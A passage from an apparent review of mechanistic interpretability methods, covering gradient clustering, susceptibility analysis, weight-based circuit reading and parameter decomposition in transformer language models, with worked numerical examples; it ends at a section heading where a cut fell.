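With gradients, they scaled the method to 100,000 tokens. They first used a random projection to reduce each gradient from millions of entries to 30,000 numbers while roughly preserving the angles between gradients. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses the same shortcut to divide training data into "modes" when the modes aren't labelled.

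For each cluster, the search for a circuit then scores every feature with a version of the attribution formula:

score = (0 − activation) · gradient of −log P(next token)

Marks and colleagues use zero in place of the activation from a corrupted prompt, and the probability of the token that actually came next in place of the comparison between chosen answers. In practice, they average the gradient over ten steps between the real activation and zero, much as EAP-IG does between two prompts. They also add up each feature's effects over all positions in the text, so nobody has to label each word's role.

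Because this uses no second prompt, it doesn't miss signals that would be the same in both prompts. In the earlier toy model, where component A raises the score of every name, the formula would find A, because removing A would lower the score of "Mary" relative to ordinary words. Miller and colleagues' objection that zero is arbitrary is weaker for features, which are zero on most tokens anyway, but it still applies to the error nodes.

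The pipeline produced thousands of circuits, and Marks and colleagues examined a few closely. In one cluster, the model continues numbered sequences. Its circuit contains succession features, which raise the score of the next number or letter, and induction features, which detect a particular earlier pattern. When "A3" has appeared earlier in the text and "A" has just appeared again, an induction feature retrieves the "3", and a succession feature turns it into "4".

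Researchers already knew of both mechanisms from experiments with hand-written prompts, so it is encouraging that they turned up here. The filter had removed tokens that repeat an earlier pair, but kept this one because "A4" had not occurred before. Induction therefore appeared as part of another behaviour's circuit, not as its own cluster.

The same cluster contains more than one mechanism. The succession features work on many numbers and letters, while each induction feature responds only to specific tokens. Another cluster consists of places where the next word is "to" before a verb. Its circuit has separate features for "to" after a word that can take it directly, as in "They were excited to", and for "to" after an object, as in "They asked us to". Each cluster had looked like a single behaviour from its examples alone, and people found the mixture only by studying the features in the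 circuit.

Marks and colleagues call the pipeline nearly fully automated but say that evaluating its clusters and circuits is an open problem. The circuits are slow to read because a single one can contain hundreds of features. Researchers usually simplify them by hand, grouping features with similar roles into larger units. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, automate this grouping by comparing the contexts in which the features are most active.

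### Letting a token belong to several groups

One way to avoid assuming a single mechanism per token is to look at how the model learned. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, use checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Their method, POLCA, selects directions in which the weights can move, mainly those along which the loss curves most sharply. It then divides each example's change in loss among these directions. To a first approximation, the share of direction b on example x between two checkpoints is

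(b · gradient of the loss on x) × (b · change in the weights)

If the weights moved by 0.1 along direction b, and the loss on example x falls by 5 per unit of movement along b, then b accounts for a drop of 0.5. A running total of these amounts over training gives a curve for each example and direction. POLCA groups examples whose curves in one direction have a similar shape, on the assumption that they improved because the model learned the same thing. It repeats this for every direction, so one token can belong to several groups. Its clustering algorithm sets the number of groups from the data and can leave outliers ungrouped.

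Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this on a language model that learns to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped the examples by their ordinary loss curves, the clusters matched the digit of the answer being predicted. POLCA found those clusters and also recovered the skill of carrying. A single token can involve both a digit position and a carry, an overlap that QDG has to ignore. This shows that the groups match a skill people already recognise, but not which components carry it out.

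Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, go further and try to rebuild a model from its quanta. They trained a transformer to turn numerals into English number names, recovered candidate quanta from its checkpoints, and assembled these into a simpler model that preserves much of the transformer's behaviour. An input can use several quanta, and one quantum can take the output of another. Their theory predicts that a model will next learn the quantum with the highest ratio of demand to difficulty, given what the model has already learned. Demand is the share of examples that need the quantum.

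One of their experiments gives a strong reason not to rely on task labels. They trained networks on artificial logic problems in which some tasks can reuse the answers to simpler ones. The networks learned the simpler tasks first when the training data included both kinds about equally often. When the complex tasks were five times as common, the networks learned most of those first, apparently by a more direct route. The tasks were the same in both cases, so only the networks' behaviour could reveal the difference. It is less clear how much of this applies to ordinary language, where nobody has a list of the correct parts.

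### DCD-Cluster and the test of separate circuits

Rai and colleagues, who had tested how well circuits transfer within 136 pairs of hand-written prompt variants, ran the same kind of test on groups that software had found. They propose data-driven circuit discovery (DCD), which adds a grouping step before the usual search. The version they tested, DCD-Cluster, works as follows:

1. Run EAP-IG on each prompt separately to get a score for every edge.
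2. For each prompt, find the smallest set of top edges that holds 99% of the total score. Record a 1 for each of these edges and a 0 for the rest.
3. Compress each prompt's list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the prompts differ most.
4. Divide the prompts into groups with k-means, an algorithm that places k centres and assigns each prompt to the nearest one.
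5. Run EAP-IG on each group and keep one circuit per group.

The algorithm is given no task or variant labels, but when Rai and colleagues ran it on mixtures of two to four tasks, every cluster in all three models contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, it divided a mixture of IOI and sequence completion into four clusters of IOI prompts and three of sequences. The circuits for the sequence clusters were highly faithful on sequences and scored close to zero on almost all the IOI prompts, and the IOI circuits showed the reverse pattern. When the researchers divided the same prompts at random, every circuit worked on both tasks.

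This result is less impressive than it looks, because the clusters may partly reflect how people corrupted the prompts. The scores depend on corrupted prompts, and each task has its own rule for making them. The rule for IOI replaces a name near the end, while the rule for sequence completion replaces tokens in every repetition. These rules alone would make the scores differ between tasks. The same problem may explain why IOI prompts with three people formed their own clusters in all three models, since they were also the only IOI prompts in which the rule replaced two names instead of one.

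Finding different mechanisms within one task is the harder test. The best candidates were the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. DCD-Cluster put 100% of the prompts from the IOI pairs and 87–99% of those from the pairs about objects in boxes into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random assignment.

The circuits separated less well than the prompts did. Four of the seven pairs showed a clear block pattern, with different circuits covering different variants, and a fifth showed a weaker one. Random splits produced a boundary in two of the seven. The difference between four and two is weak evidence because there are only seven pairs, and three of them are the same comparison between names and letters in different models. On the other 129 pairs, DCD-Cluster's circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random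 splits.

The algorithm also sometimes separated prompts that seem to share a mechanism. In GPT-2 small and Llama, it put nearly all the sequence-completion prompts that need the shortest match in a separate cluster, yet the circuits for the three match lengths were interchangeable in the transfer tests. Different scores are therefore not good evidence of separate mechanisms, even though similar scores are some evidence of a shared one.

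Rai and colleagues present the clusters only as hypotheses about mechanisms, which is about as much as these results support. Errors in EAP-IG would also affect the clusters. Li and Subramani found that attribution methods give substantially different results, so another method might well produce different clusters.

### What a person still chooses

The three clustering pipelines remove different parts of the task design.

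| Choice | QDG | Sparse feature circuits | DCD-Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Confident predictions in ordinary text, without simple copying | The same, with a slightly different filter | Prompts written for known tasks |
| Contrast | None | Zero | A corrupted prompt for every clean one |
| Metric | Loss on the actual next token | Loss on the actual next token | Logit difference between right and wrong answers |
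| Number of clusters | 400 in the main example | Set to give as many clusters as possible with more than one context | Estimated across tasks, but fixed by hand within a task |
| What each cluster means | A person reads the examples | A person reads the examples and the circuit | A person compares the clusters with known labels |

DCD-Cluster still needs most of the human input that ordinary circuit discovery needs. Its prompts came from templates for four familiar tasks, and someone had to write the rule that corrupts each kind of prompt. It doesn't assume that all the prompts for a task use one mechanism, but it cannot run on a random web page until somebody supplies a contrast and a wrong answer for each token. The pipeline of Marks and colleagues can run on ordinary text, but it lacks a systematic test of whether its clusters have different circuits. A researcher could combine the two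 methods by clustering tokens by their zero-ablation scores, finding a circuit for each cluster, and testing every circuit on the other clusters.

Using ordinary text is also a human choice, though it restricts the inputs less than a template does. People wrote the text in The Pile, so the behaviours that occur most often in it are those that suit human writing and code. Filtering narrows the range further. Keeping only confident predictions excludes most of what is difficult for a model, and removing copied tokens much of what induction heads do.

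The number of clusters is the hardest choice to automate. For mixtures of tasks, Rai and colleagues used the gap statistic, which compares how tight the clusters are with how tight they would be in data without real groups. It gave seven clusters for two tasks in GPT-2 small, seven for three tasks in Qwen2.5, and eleven for four tasks in Llama. Within a single task, it typically gave about ten clusters for only two or three variants. The researchers therefore set the number to match the variants they had written, which they call "an oracle choice". The random splits used the same number, so comparing them with the clusters is fair, but a user with unfamiliar data would not know what number to enter.

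There may be no single correct number of groups. Two-person and three-person IOI prompts share much of their computation, so treating them as either one group or two can be reasonable, depending on how large a difference matters for the purpose. A program could choose the division whose circuits transfer least between groups, but a person would still have to decide how large a loss of faithfulness counts as a failure to transfer, just as people have to choose a threshold in ACDC.

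## Can a model's response to shifts in its data reveal circuits without a task?

Gradient clustering compares individual predictions with one another. A related method measures how each component of the subject model would respond if the training data changed slightly. Physicists do something similar when they apply a weak magnetic field to a material and measure how much its magnetisation changes. They call the rate of change the material's susceptibility. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a susceptibility for neural networks. A small shift in the data, such as extra weight on one token in one context, takes the place of the magnetic field, and the response is the change in a component's expected loss.

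### From sampled weights to a susceptibility

Retraining the model for every possible shift would cost far too much. Baker and colleagues instead make small random changes to the trained model:

1. Choose a component, such as one attention head, and freeze all the weights outside it.
2. Sample many settings of the component's weights near the trained ones, favouring settings with a low average loss on ordinary text. The usual sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), takes gradient-descent steps with added noise and pulls the weights back towards their trained values.
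3. At each setting, record the average loss on ordinary text and the loss on one particular token in its context.
4. Calculate how the two vary together.

The susceptibility of the component to that token is

χ = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L]

C is the component, x is the context and y is the token that follows x. ℓ_xy is the loss on y after x, and L is the average loss over the data. φ_C is the rise in L above its value at the trained weights when only C's weights change. Cov is the covariance over the sampled settings, which is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages.

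Suppose the average loss at the trained weights is 3.0, and the sampler returns four settings of one head. Token A is the "ley" in a second mention of "Dursley", and token B is an ordinary word ending.

| Setting | L | φ_C | Loss on A | A's loss − L | Loss on B | B's loss − L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | −2.1 | 2.5 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | −1.8 | 2.5 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | −1.8 | 2.2 | −1.1 |
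| 4 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 | −1.5 | 2.2 | −1.2 |
| Average | 3.25 | 0.25 | 1.45 | −1.8 | 2.35 | −0.9 |

For A, the settings that damage the model most overall also damage this prediction most. The covariance is 0.0225, so χ = −0.0225. For B, the prediction improves as the model gets worse overall. The covariance is −0.0275, so χ = 0.0275.

This covariance gives the response to a change in the data because extra weight on a token would make the sampler more often draw settings that predict that token well. If a small shift towards A multiplies each setting's weight by e^(−0.1 × (A's loss − L)), the average of φ_C falls from 0.25 to about 0.2478. This change, 0.1 × χ, can be calculated without new samples.

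After subtracting each head's average, Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as the head "expressing" the continuation and a positive one as "suppressing" it. Those words suggest a direct effect on the prediction, which the covariance doesn't establish. A preliminary comparison with neurons that directly raise or lower a token's logit found no simple relation. Susceptibilities also correlated very little with the change in loss after ablation. Baker and colleagues think this indicates that the measure contains new information, but it also means that a susceptibility can't replace an attribution score.

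The method needs no corrupted prompt or list of answers, but it still uses a contrast. The formula subtracts L, which compares each token with the data as a whole. If changing a head raised the loss on every token by the same amount, ℓ_xy − L would not vary and the head's susceptibility would be zero for every token.

### Reading the response matrix

Repeating the calculation for many tokens and heads produces a response matrix, with one row per token and one column per head. Principal component analysis then finds the main directions in which the rows differ, largest first. Each principal component has a score for every token and a loading for every head. If some heads respond one way to repeated phrases and the other heads respond the opposite way, a single component can connect repeated phrases to that group of heads.

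Baker and colleagues applied this to a transformer with 3 million parameters, trained on text from the Pile. It has two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLP layers. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets and analysed the two layers separately.

| Principal component | Variance, first layer | Variance, second layer | Main pattern in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Boundaries between words |
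| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word endings against repeated pairs of tokens |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets |

The first principal component has similar loadings on every head, so it does little to distinguish their roles. The second separates the induction circuit from the other heads. Earlier studies of this model had identified two induction heads, two heads that attend to the previous token and one that attends to the current token. These five have positive loadings on the second component, and the other eleven heads have negative ones. If the signs were random, a layer of eight heads would show the known split about once in 128 tries. The same separation appeared in all four models that the researchers trained from different random starts.

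The third principal component is less clear. Five heads have positive loadings on it, and earlier ablation experiments had linked three of them to matching brackets.

The clean split between heads depends partly on analysing the layers separately. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) put all sixteen heads in one matrix, and the loadings on the second principal component were broadly positive in the first layer and negative in the second. The five heads of the induction circuit still stood out within their layers, but the sign alone no longer identified them. Someone who didn't already know the circuit would have had less reason to group them together.

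### The spacing fin

*Embryology of a Language Model* also follows the susceptibilities through training. It plots each token in context as a dot using UMAP, a technique for drawing points with many coordinates in two or three dimensions, so that tokens with similar susceptibilities appear close together. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the repeated pairs separated from the other tokens, and the second principal component's share of the variance in the susceptibilities rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. Other measurements of the same model had indicated that its induction heads grew mostly during this period.

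The plots also contained an unexpected protruding group of spaces and line breaks, which Wang, Baker and colleagues call the spacing fin. Its tokens follow other spacing tokens, and those further out along the fin have more spaces before them, in one case 665. The researchers infer that the model has developed some way to count spaces. They can't fully explain how it does this, and the structure doesn't obviously belong to a small set of heads. They also note that the fin is probably prominent partly because the tokenizer often makes a space its own token.

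UMAP can distort distances, but the susceptibilities themselves change steadily with the number of preceding spaces. This is good evidence that the model really responds differently to these tokens. Nobody has shown which heads count the spaces or how they exchange information, so the finding doesn't yet identify a circuit.

### 510 clusters in Pythia-14M

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a larger model, the 14-million-parameter Pythia-14M, and a much larger sample. They took 60,000 tokens, each with its context, from each of 13 parts of the Pile (780,000 in all) and calculated every attention head's susceptibility to each token. They then subtracted each token's average susceptibility across heads, which removes the uniform response that had dominated in the smaller model.

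To group the tokens, they linked each one to its nearest neighbours and searched for sets with low conductance, meaning that few of a set's links lead outside it. The search returned 510 clusters. Tokens with the same spelling often fell into different clusters. For example, asterisks for multiplication were separate from asterisks for italics, and the opening bracket in "f(x)" was separate from the one in "(a)". Other clusters combined different tokens with a common role, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject. The gradient clusters from the last section mostly shared a single predicted token, so the new clusters are better candidates for patterns that don't depend on a particular word.

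Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters with a theory of modes. Imagine a table that lists the probability of every next token after every context. Singular value decomposition breaks this table into simpler patterns, the modes, and the susceptibility to a token is then a weighted sum:

χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) · χ_αβ − χ̄

The subscripts α and β label modes, s_αβ(xy) measures how much that pair accounts for y following x, χ_αβ is the model's response to the pair, and χ̄ is a constant that makes the average zero. The weights s depend only on the data, while the responses χ_αβ also depend on the model. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons therefore get similar susceptibilities. A cluster reflects a pattern in the text that the model responds to, but doesn't by itself reveal the steps the model uses to predict the token.

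To check the clusters against another method, Gordon and colleagues searched for a sparse autoencoder feature for each cluster that was unusually active on its tokens and much less active on others. They found one for 259 clusters, or 50.8%. The features came from a different model, Pythia-70M, which was also trained on the Pile, so the matches are better evidence that both methods detect real patterns in that text than that they identify the same mechanisms. The 251 unmatched clusters aren't necessarily spurious, since each token belongs to only one cluster but can activate several features.

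The clusters also held together in larger models. When Gordon and colleagues recalculated the susceptibilities in Pythia models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the original clusters had conductance well below 1, while random sets of tokens stayed at about 1. But clustering the larger models directly produced only 241 to 358 clusters. Larger models presumably distinguish more patterns, so the drop suggests that the method gets worse at finding them. Gordon and colleagues mention harder sampling and noisier distances as possible reasons.

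### Does changing the data change the circuit?

A susceptibility describes weights sampled near the trained ones. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) contrasts this with what a network does when its training continues, and notes that the framework doesn't address whether the response is reproducible. Wang and Murfet (2026) tested the predictions in *Patterning* by training new models.

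They used the response matrix in reverse to calculate what change in the data should produce a desired change in the heads. If the desired change lies along one principal component, the required change in the data is to reweight tokens according to their scores on that component. For the 3-million-parameter model, they selected the tokens with large negative scores on the second principal component, many of them repeats of earlier phrases. They then trained sixteen new models, four at each of four weights on the loss from these tokens.

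| Weight on the selected tokens | Effect on the induction circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Induction heads almost entirely failed to form |
| 1 (ordinary training) | One induction head, sometimes two |
| 2 | Formed sooner than in ordinary training |
| 4 | Formed sooner and more strongly, often with three induction heads |

Wang and Murfet measured the induction heads with the attention test from Olsson and colleagues, which is independent of susceptibilities. The result shows that the data side of the second principal component is causally connected to the circuit, but it is weaker evidence that susceptibilities were needed to find that connection. Induction heads predict repeated text, so removing much of the reward for doing so should hinder them however the tokens are chosen. A comparison with models in which a simple rule selects the repeated pairs would show how much the principal component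 adds.

In their second experiment, Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data also fit a simpler rule, that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. To see which rule a model had learned, they tested it on strings for which the two rules give different answers. Models trained on the original data had an average accuracy of 0.310 on these strings, where 1 means always following the nesting rule.

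Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find strings that should make one rule harder to maintain than the other, and generated more of each kind. With extra strings that were almost correctly nested, all 100 new models learned the counting rule, and average accuracy fell to 0.004. Extra strings with almost equal counts raised it to 0.497, as intended, but for an unexpected reason. The researchers had designed these strings to make the counting solution more complex, as measured by how tightly the data constrain the weights. The strings instead made both solutions simpler, and simplified the nesting solution more. Susceptibilities can therefore help researchers steer a model toward one algorithm over another, although here they knew both algorithms beforehand.

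### Results at a billion parameters and above

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the approach to a reward model with 9 billion parameters, which scores how good an answer is. Like many reward models, it favoured long and heavily formatted answers. They calculated susceptibilities for 74,508 training examples, reweighted the examples and trained again. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on test questions where style favours the wrong answer, and fell by 14.0 points where it favours the right one. The overall score hardly changed.

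So the calculation is feasible at this size. But Wang, Donoway and Murfet measured the response of the loss on easy, normal and hard parts of a benchmark, not the response of each head. They did not look for circuits, and people had designed the benchmark's divisions to expose an already known bias.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, made a more direct comparison with a circuit. They first used interventions to identify 26 components that help Pythia-1B close brackets. They then measured the learning coefficient of each of the model's 144 heads and MLP layers, which is how tightly the data constrain that component's weights. A head's susceptibility is roughly the rate at which its learning coefficient changes as the data shift.

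In the fully trained model, the ranking of components by learning coefficient had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by the effect of zero ablation. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16. Over the course of training, changes in a simpler measure of constraint, based on the curvature of the loss, had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in a component's ablation effect. But comparing each component's curvature with the median ablation effect across all components gave nearly the same figure, 0.50. Most of the agreement therefore came from a trend shared by the whole model, which doesn't distinguish the components in a circuit from the rest.

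Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the sampler, SGLD. At the standard settings of a widely used software library, it moved the weights by about three to seven times their typical size, and no run ended in the region where the model's predictions stayed nearly the same. A pull strong enough to keep the weights there, about 7,000 times the standard one, left the data with almost no influence on the samples. This doesn't invalidate the clusters, because Ji and colleagues did not calculate susceptibilities and Gordon and colleagues used a modified sampler. But susceptibilities from large models need a check that the samples still describe the trained network. As of November 2026, the evidence that susceptibilities can pick out a circuit's heads still comes from the 3-million-parameter model.

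### Discovered, or recognised?

Susceptibility analysis is task-free in the sense that nobody names a behaviour, writes a contrast or lists correct answers before the calculation. But people still decide which components to measure, which text to use and how to interpret the results.

The components in these language-model studies are attention heads. Pythia-14M also has MLP layers, but Gordon and colleagues did not measure their responses, so a computation inside those layers could appear only indirectly. Because the units are fixed in advance, the method also can't find a circuit made of parts of heads. The response matrix doesn't contain edges, either. It grouped the five induction-circuit heads, but it was earlier work that showed that some of them pass information to others.

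As in gradient clustering, the text came from the Pile, but the method doesn't depend on human writing. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, trained a transformer on random grids in which a path of filled cells connects the bottom to the top. The susceptibilities suggested that the model would learn about such paths more easily from sparsely filled grids, and retraining confirmed this. However, Hitchcock and colleagues chose to vary the density of the grids and to single out the cells essential to a path. They also measured how the loss responded, rather than how individual heads did.

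People apply their own categories when they interpret the output. Baker and colleagues sorted tokens into six kinds, including word starts, word endings and induction patterns. An induction pattern is a pair of tokens that appeared earlier in the text and in which the second token follows the first at most 5% of the time in general. Later studies used eight and then ten kinds. The principal components and clusters don't depend on these categories, but names such as "the induction component" do. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the labels for the 510 clusters, and people reviewed them.

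| Result | Known beforehand? | What identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Five heads of the induction circuit | Yes, in the same model | A list of heads from earlier studies |
| Heads for closing brackets | Partly | Earlier ablation experiments |
| Spacing fin | No | A plot coloured by token category, then a count of preceding spaces |
| 510 clusters | Not as a set, though many are familiar patterns in text | Labels from a language model, reviewed by people |

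The induction result is a successful check on the method, but the check was possible only because the answer was already known. Otherwise, researchers would have known only that the second principal component was a direction explaining 0.39% of the variance in one layer. They might still have noticed the repeated phrases at one end of that direction, but they would have needed other experiments to learn what the heads do with those phrases.

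The spacing fin and many of the clusters are more plausibly discoveries, but they are groups of inputs, not circuits. To find a circuit from a cluster, a researcher could ablate the heads that respond to it most strongly and test whether the model's predictions get worse on that cluster than on other inputs. But susceptibilities and ablation effects were almost uncorrelated in the small model, so the heads that respond most strongly may not be the ones the predictions depend on.

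## Can circuits be read from the weights without choosing a task?

All the methods described so far run the subject model on text. But a model's mechanisms must be in its weights, which don't change from prompt to prompt, so a researcher might hope to find circuits by reading the weights directly.

### Where a head looks and what it moves

Elhage and colleagues tried this in 2021 on transformers with one or two attention layers and no MLP layers. An attention head has four weight matrices: query, key, value and output. The first two determine which earlier positions it attends to, and the other two determine what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues multiplied each pair into a single matrix:

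W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K and W_OV = W_O W_V

If xᵢ and xⱼ are the residual-stream vectors at positions i and j, the head's attention score from i to j is xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, apart from scaling. The head converts its scores into weights that add up to 1, so how much it attends to each position depends on the QK matrix. It then uses the OV matrix to compute what to move from each position, multiplies each result W_OV xⱼ by the weight on position j, and adds these products to the stream at i.

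In a one-layer model, the stream that a head reads holds little besides the token at each position. Elhage and colleagues could therefore expand the two matrices into tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. One table shows how strongly each token attends to each earlier token, and the other shows how much attending to a token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. With about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, which is too many to read, but the largest entries are informative.

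The tables also predict mistakes. If a head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". One table links "keep" to "in" and "at", and the other links it to "mind" and "bay", but neither records which preposition goes with which noun. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors without running a prompt.

### Copying and eigenvalues

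A program can look for copying without knowing what any token means, because a copying head raises the logit of whatever token it attends to. Let M be the matrix that maps attended tokens to their effects on the logits. An eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λ is a mixture v of tokens for which Mv = λv. If λ is positive, attending to that mixture raises the logits of the same mixture. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a large majority of positive eigenvalues suggests copying. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads.

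The measure can mislead, as a vocabulary of two tokens shows:

| | Attend to token 1 | Attend to token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in logit of token 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Change in logit of token 2 | 3 | 4 |

A head's matrix for two tokens can have −1 and 4 on its diagonal and eigenvalues of 1 and 2. Both eigenvalues are positive, yet attending to token 1 lowers token 1's logit. Eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, here 3, so positive eigenvalues guarantee copying only on average across tokens. Elhage and colleagues also saw heads in slightly larger models that seem to copy a mixture of gender, number and tense instead of particular words, and they were unsure what should count as copying.

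### How two heads make induction

Induction needs two heads in different layers. Suppose the residual stream has only four numbers at each position. The first two represent the current token, with X as (1, 0) and Y as (0, 1), and the last two start at zero.

1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends one position back. Its OV matrix copies the first two numbers from there into the last two numbers here.
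2. An induction head in the second layer computes its query from the first two numbers and its keys from the last two. Its score is 1 wherever the recorded previous token matches the current token, and 0 elsewhere.
3. The induction head's OV matrix copies the token at the matching position into the prediction.

In the sequence "X Y X", the second position holds Y and a record that X came before it. That record matches the final X, so the induction head predicts Y next.

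The heads work together because the first writes to the numbers that the second one's keys read. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, and they measure it with a composition score:

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

W_OV belongs to the earlier head and W_QK to the later one. The norm ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is zero if the later head's keys read nothing that the earlier head writes. Queries and values have similar scores.

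Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, argue that this score gives too much importance to a few directions with large weights. Their alternative ignores the size of the weights and measures only how far the directions one head writes to overlap with those another head reads:

PK = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θₘ

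The θ's are the principal angles between the two sets of directions, and m is the number of dimensions a head works in (64 in GPT-2 small). In the four-number example, m is 2, and the previous-token head's output has an overlap of 2 with the induction head's keys and 0 with its queries.

In a two-layer attention-only model, Yamagiwa and colleagues found a high projection kernel for only two of the pairs they examined, which linked the two main previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. The composition score was high for only one of those two pairs and relatively high for many others. In GPT-2 small, the largest overlaps included links from previous-token heads to induction heads, and from a head that steers attention away from the repeated name in IOI to heads that copy the other name. The calculation therefore recovered some of the IOI circuit's connections without using an IOI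 sentence.

Yamagiwa and colleagues did not recover the heads' roles from the weights. They took the labels from Wang and colleagues' IOI study and from scores of the heads' behavior. Without those labels, the result would be a list of head pairs. Among the 20 largest overlaps between outputs and values, only one linked two heads with known roles. An overlap shows that one head can read what another writes, but not when this happens or whether it matters.

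### Why direct reading gets harder

In an attention-only model, once the attention weights are fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so a researcher can multiply matrices from input to output. MLP layers prevent this because their neurons are nonlinear. A simple kind of neuron outputs the sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. If it receives 3 and −2, it outputs 1, and removing the −2 raises the output to 3. If it receives only the −2, it outputs 0, and removing the −2 changes nothing. The effect of an input therefore depends on the other inputs, which the weights don't determine. Elhage and colleagues reported much less success with MLP layers than with attention.

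The other difficulty is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, three arrows in a plane, 120° apart, can represent three concepts. Each concept also registers as −0.5 along the other two arrows, but this does little harm if the concepts rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues think the residual stream is under pressure to do something like this, because halfway through a 50-layer transformer, about 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. A single weight may then serve several unrelated mechanisms, and reading weights one at a time would mix those mechanisms together.

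### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition tries to separate a network's mechanisms by rewriting its weights as a sum of parts, only a few of which are needed on any one input. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, trained parts each as large as the whole network. For each input, it used gradients to select the k most important parts and trained them to reproduce the network's output. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) identify three problems with this method: it needs a lot of memory, researchers have to guess k, and gradients are often a poor measure of importance.

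Their stochastic version (SPD) splits each weight matrix W into rank-one parts:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part reads the input along one direction, v, and writes a proportional amount along another, u. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A second network, trained at the same time, gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1 for each input. SPD then multiplies the part by

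m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the part stays fully on. If g is 0, it can be anywhere from fully off to fully on. Training rewards parts that add up to the original weights and keep the output the same under these random masks, and it penalises high importance. The result should be a small set of necessary parts for each input.

The random amounts help SPD detect important parts whose effects cancel out. Suppose one part adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a method that always removed them together could treat both as unnecessary. Removing only one changes the logit by 3. SPD tests unequal removals like this, so it should mark both parts as important.

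### Recovering induction in a toy model

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted SPD to transformers and tested it on induction. The test model had two attention layers with one head each. Its training sequences were random tokens with a special marker inserted twice, at a random place and at the end, and the model had to predict the token that followed the first marker.

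The decomposition used a single part in five of the six query, key and value matrices, and each part was important mainly where the two-step explanation predicts. In the first layer, the token after the marker attends to the marker, and in the second, the final marker attends to that token. The remaining matrix, which carries the token's identity to the end, used 11 parts. Christensen and Smith think it needs more because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens.

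This is good evidence that the method can recover an algorithm from weights without a corrupted prompt. But the researchers had designed the data so that only induction could solve the task, and they scored only the final token. In effect, they had already chosen the behaviour, as in the repeated-random-token test.

### A language model with 67 million parameters

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a small but complete language model. Four of the eight researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), uses random masks as well as gradient steps that search for the permitted mask values that damage the output most. It then trains the parts to withstand these values. It also penalises parts that are important on many inputs, which makes it less likely to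 merge unrelated mechanisms.

The model has four layers with six attention heads each and was trained on text from the Pile. VPD could use up to 38,912 parts for the 24 weight matrices in the attention and MLP layers, but only about 10,000 of those parts were ever important. On average, the model needed 205 parts at each token.

The number of parts VPD uses does not seem to depend much on how many the researcher allows. In separate runs with between half and four times the original capacity, it used about 6,500 to 7,000 parts by a stricter count. Transcoders, which like sparse autoencoders learn a dictionary of features, used more features whenever more were available. VPD avoids splitting a mechanism into needlessly specialised parts because the masks would sometimes turn several of them on together and distort the output. This is an advantage over the gradient clustering methods, where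 researchers had trouble choosing the number of clusters.

The decomposition is still approximate. Turning on only the important parts raises the loss from the original model's 2.71 to 2.94, a level the model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. The decomposition also has limited robustness to adversarial masks, because combinations of supposedly unimportant parts can still severely disrupt the output. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging mask, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, but after 160 steps it was 25.3.

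### One behaviour spread over several heads

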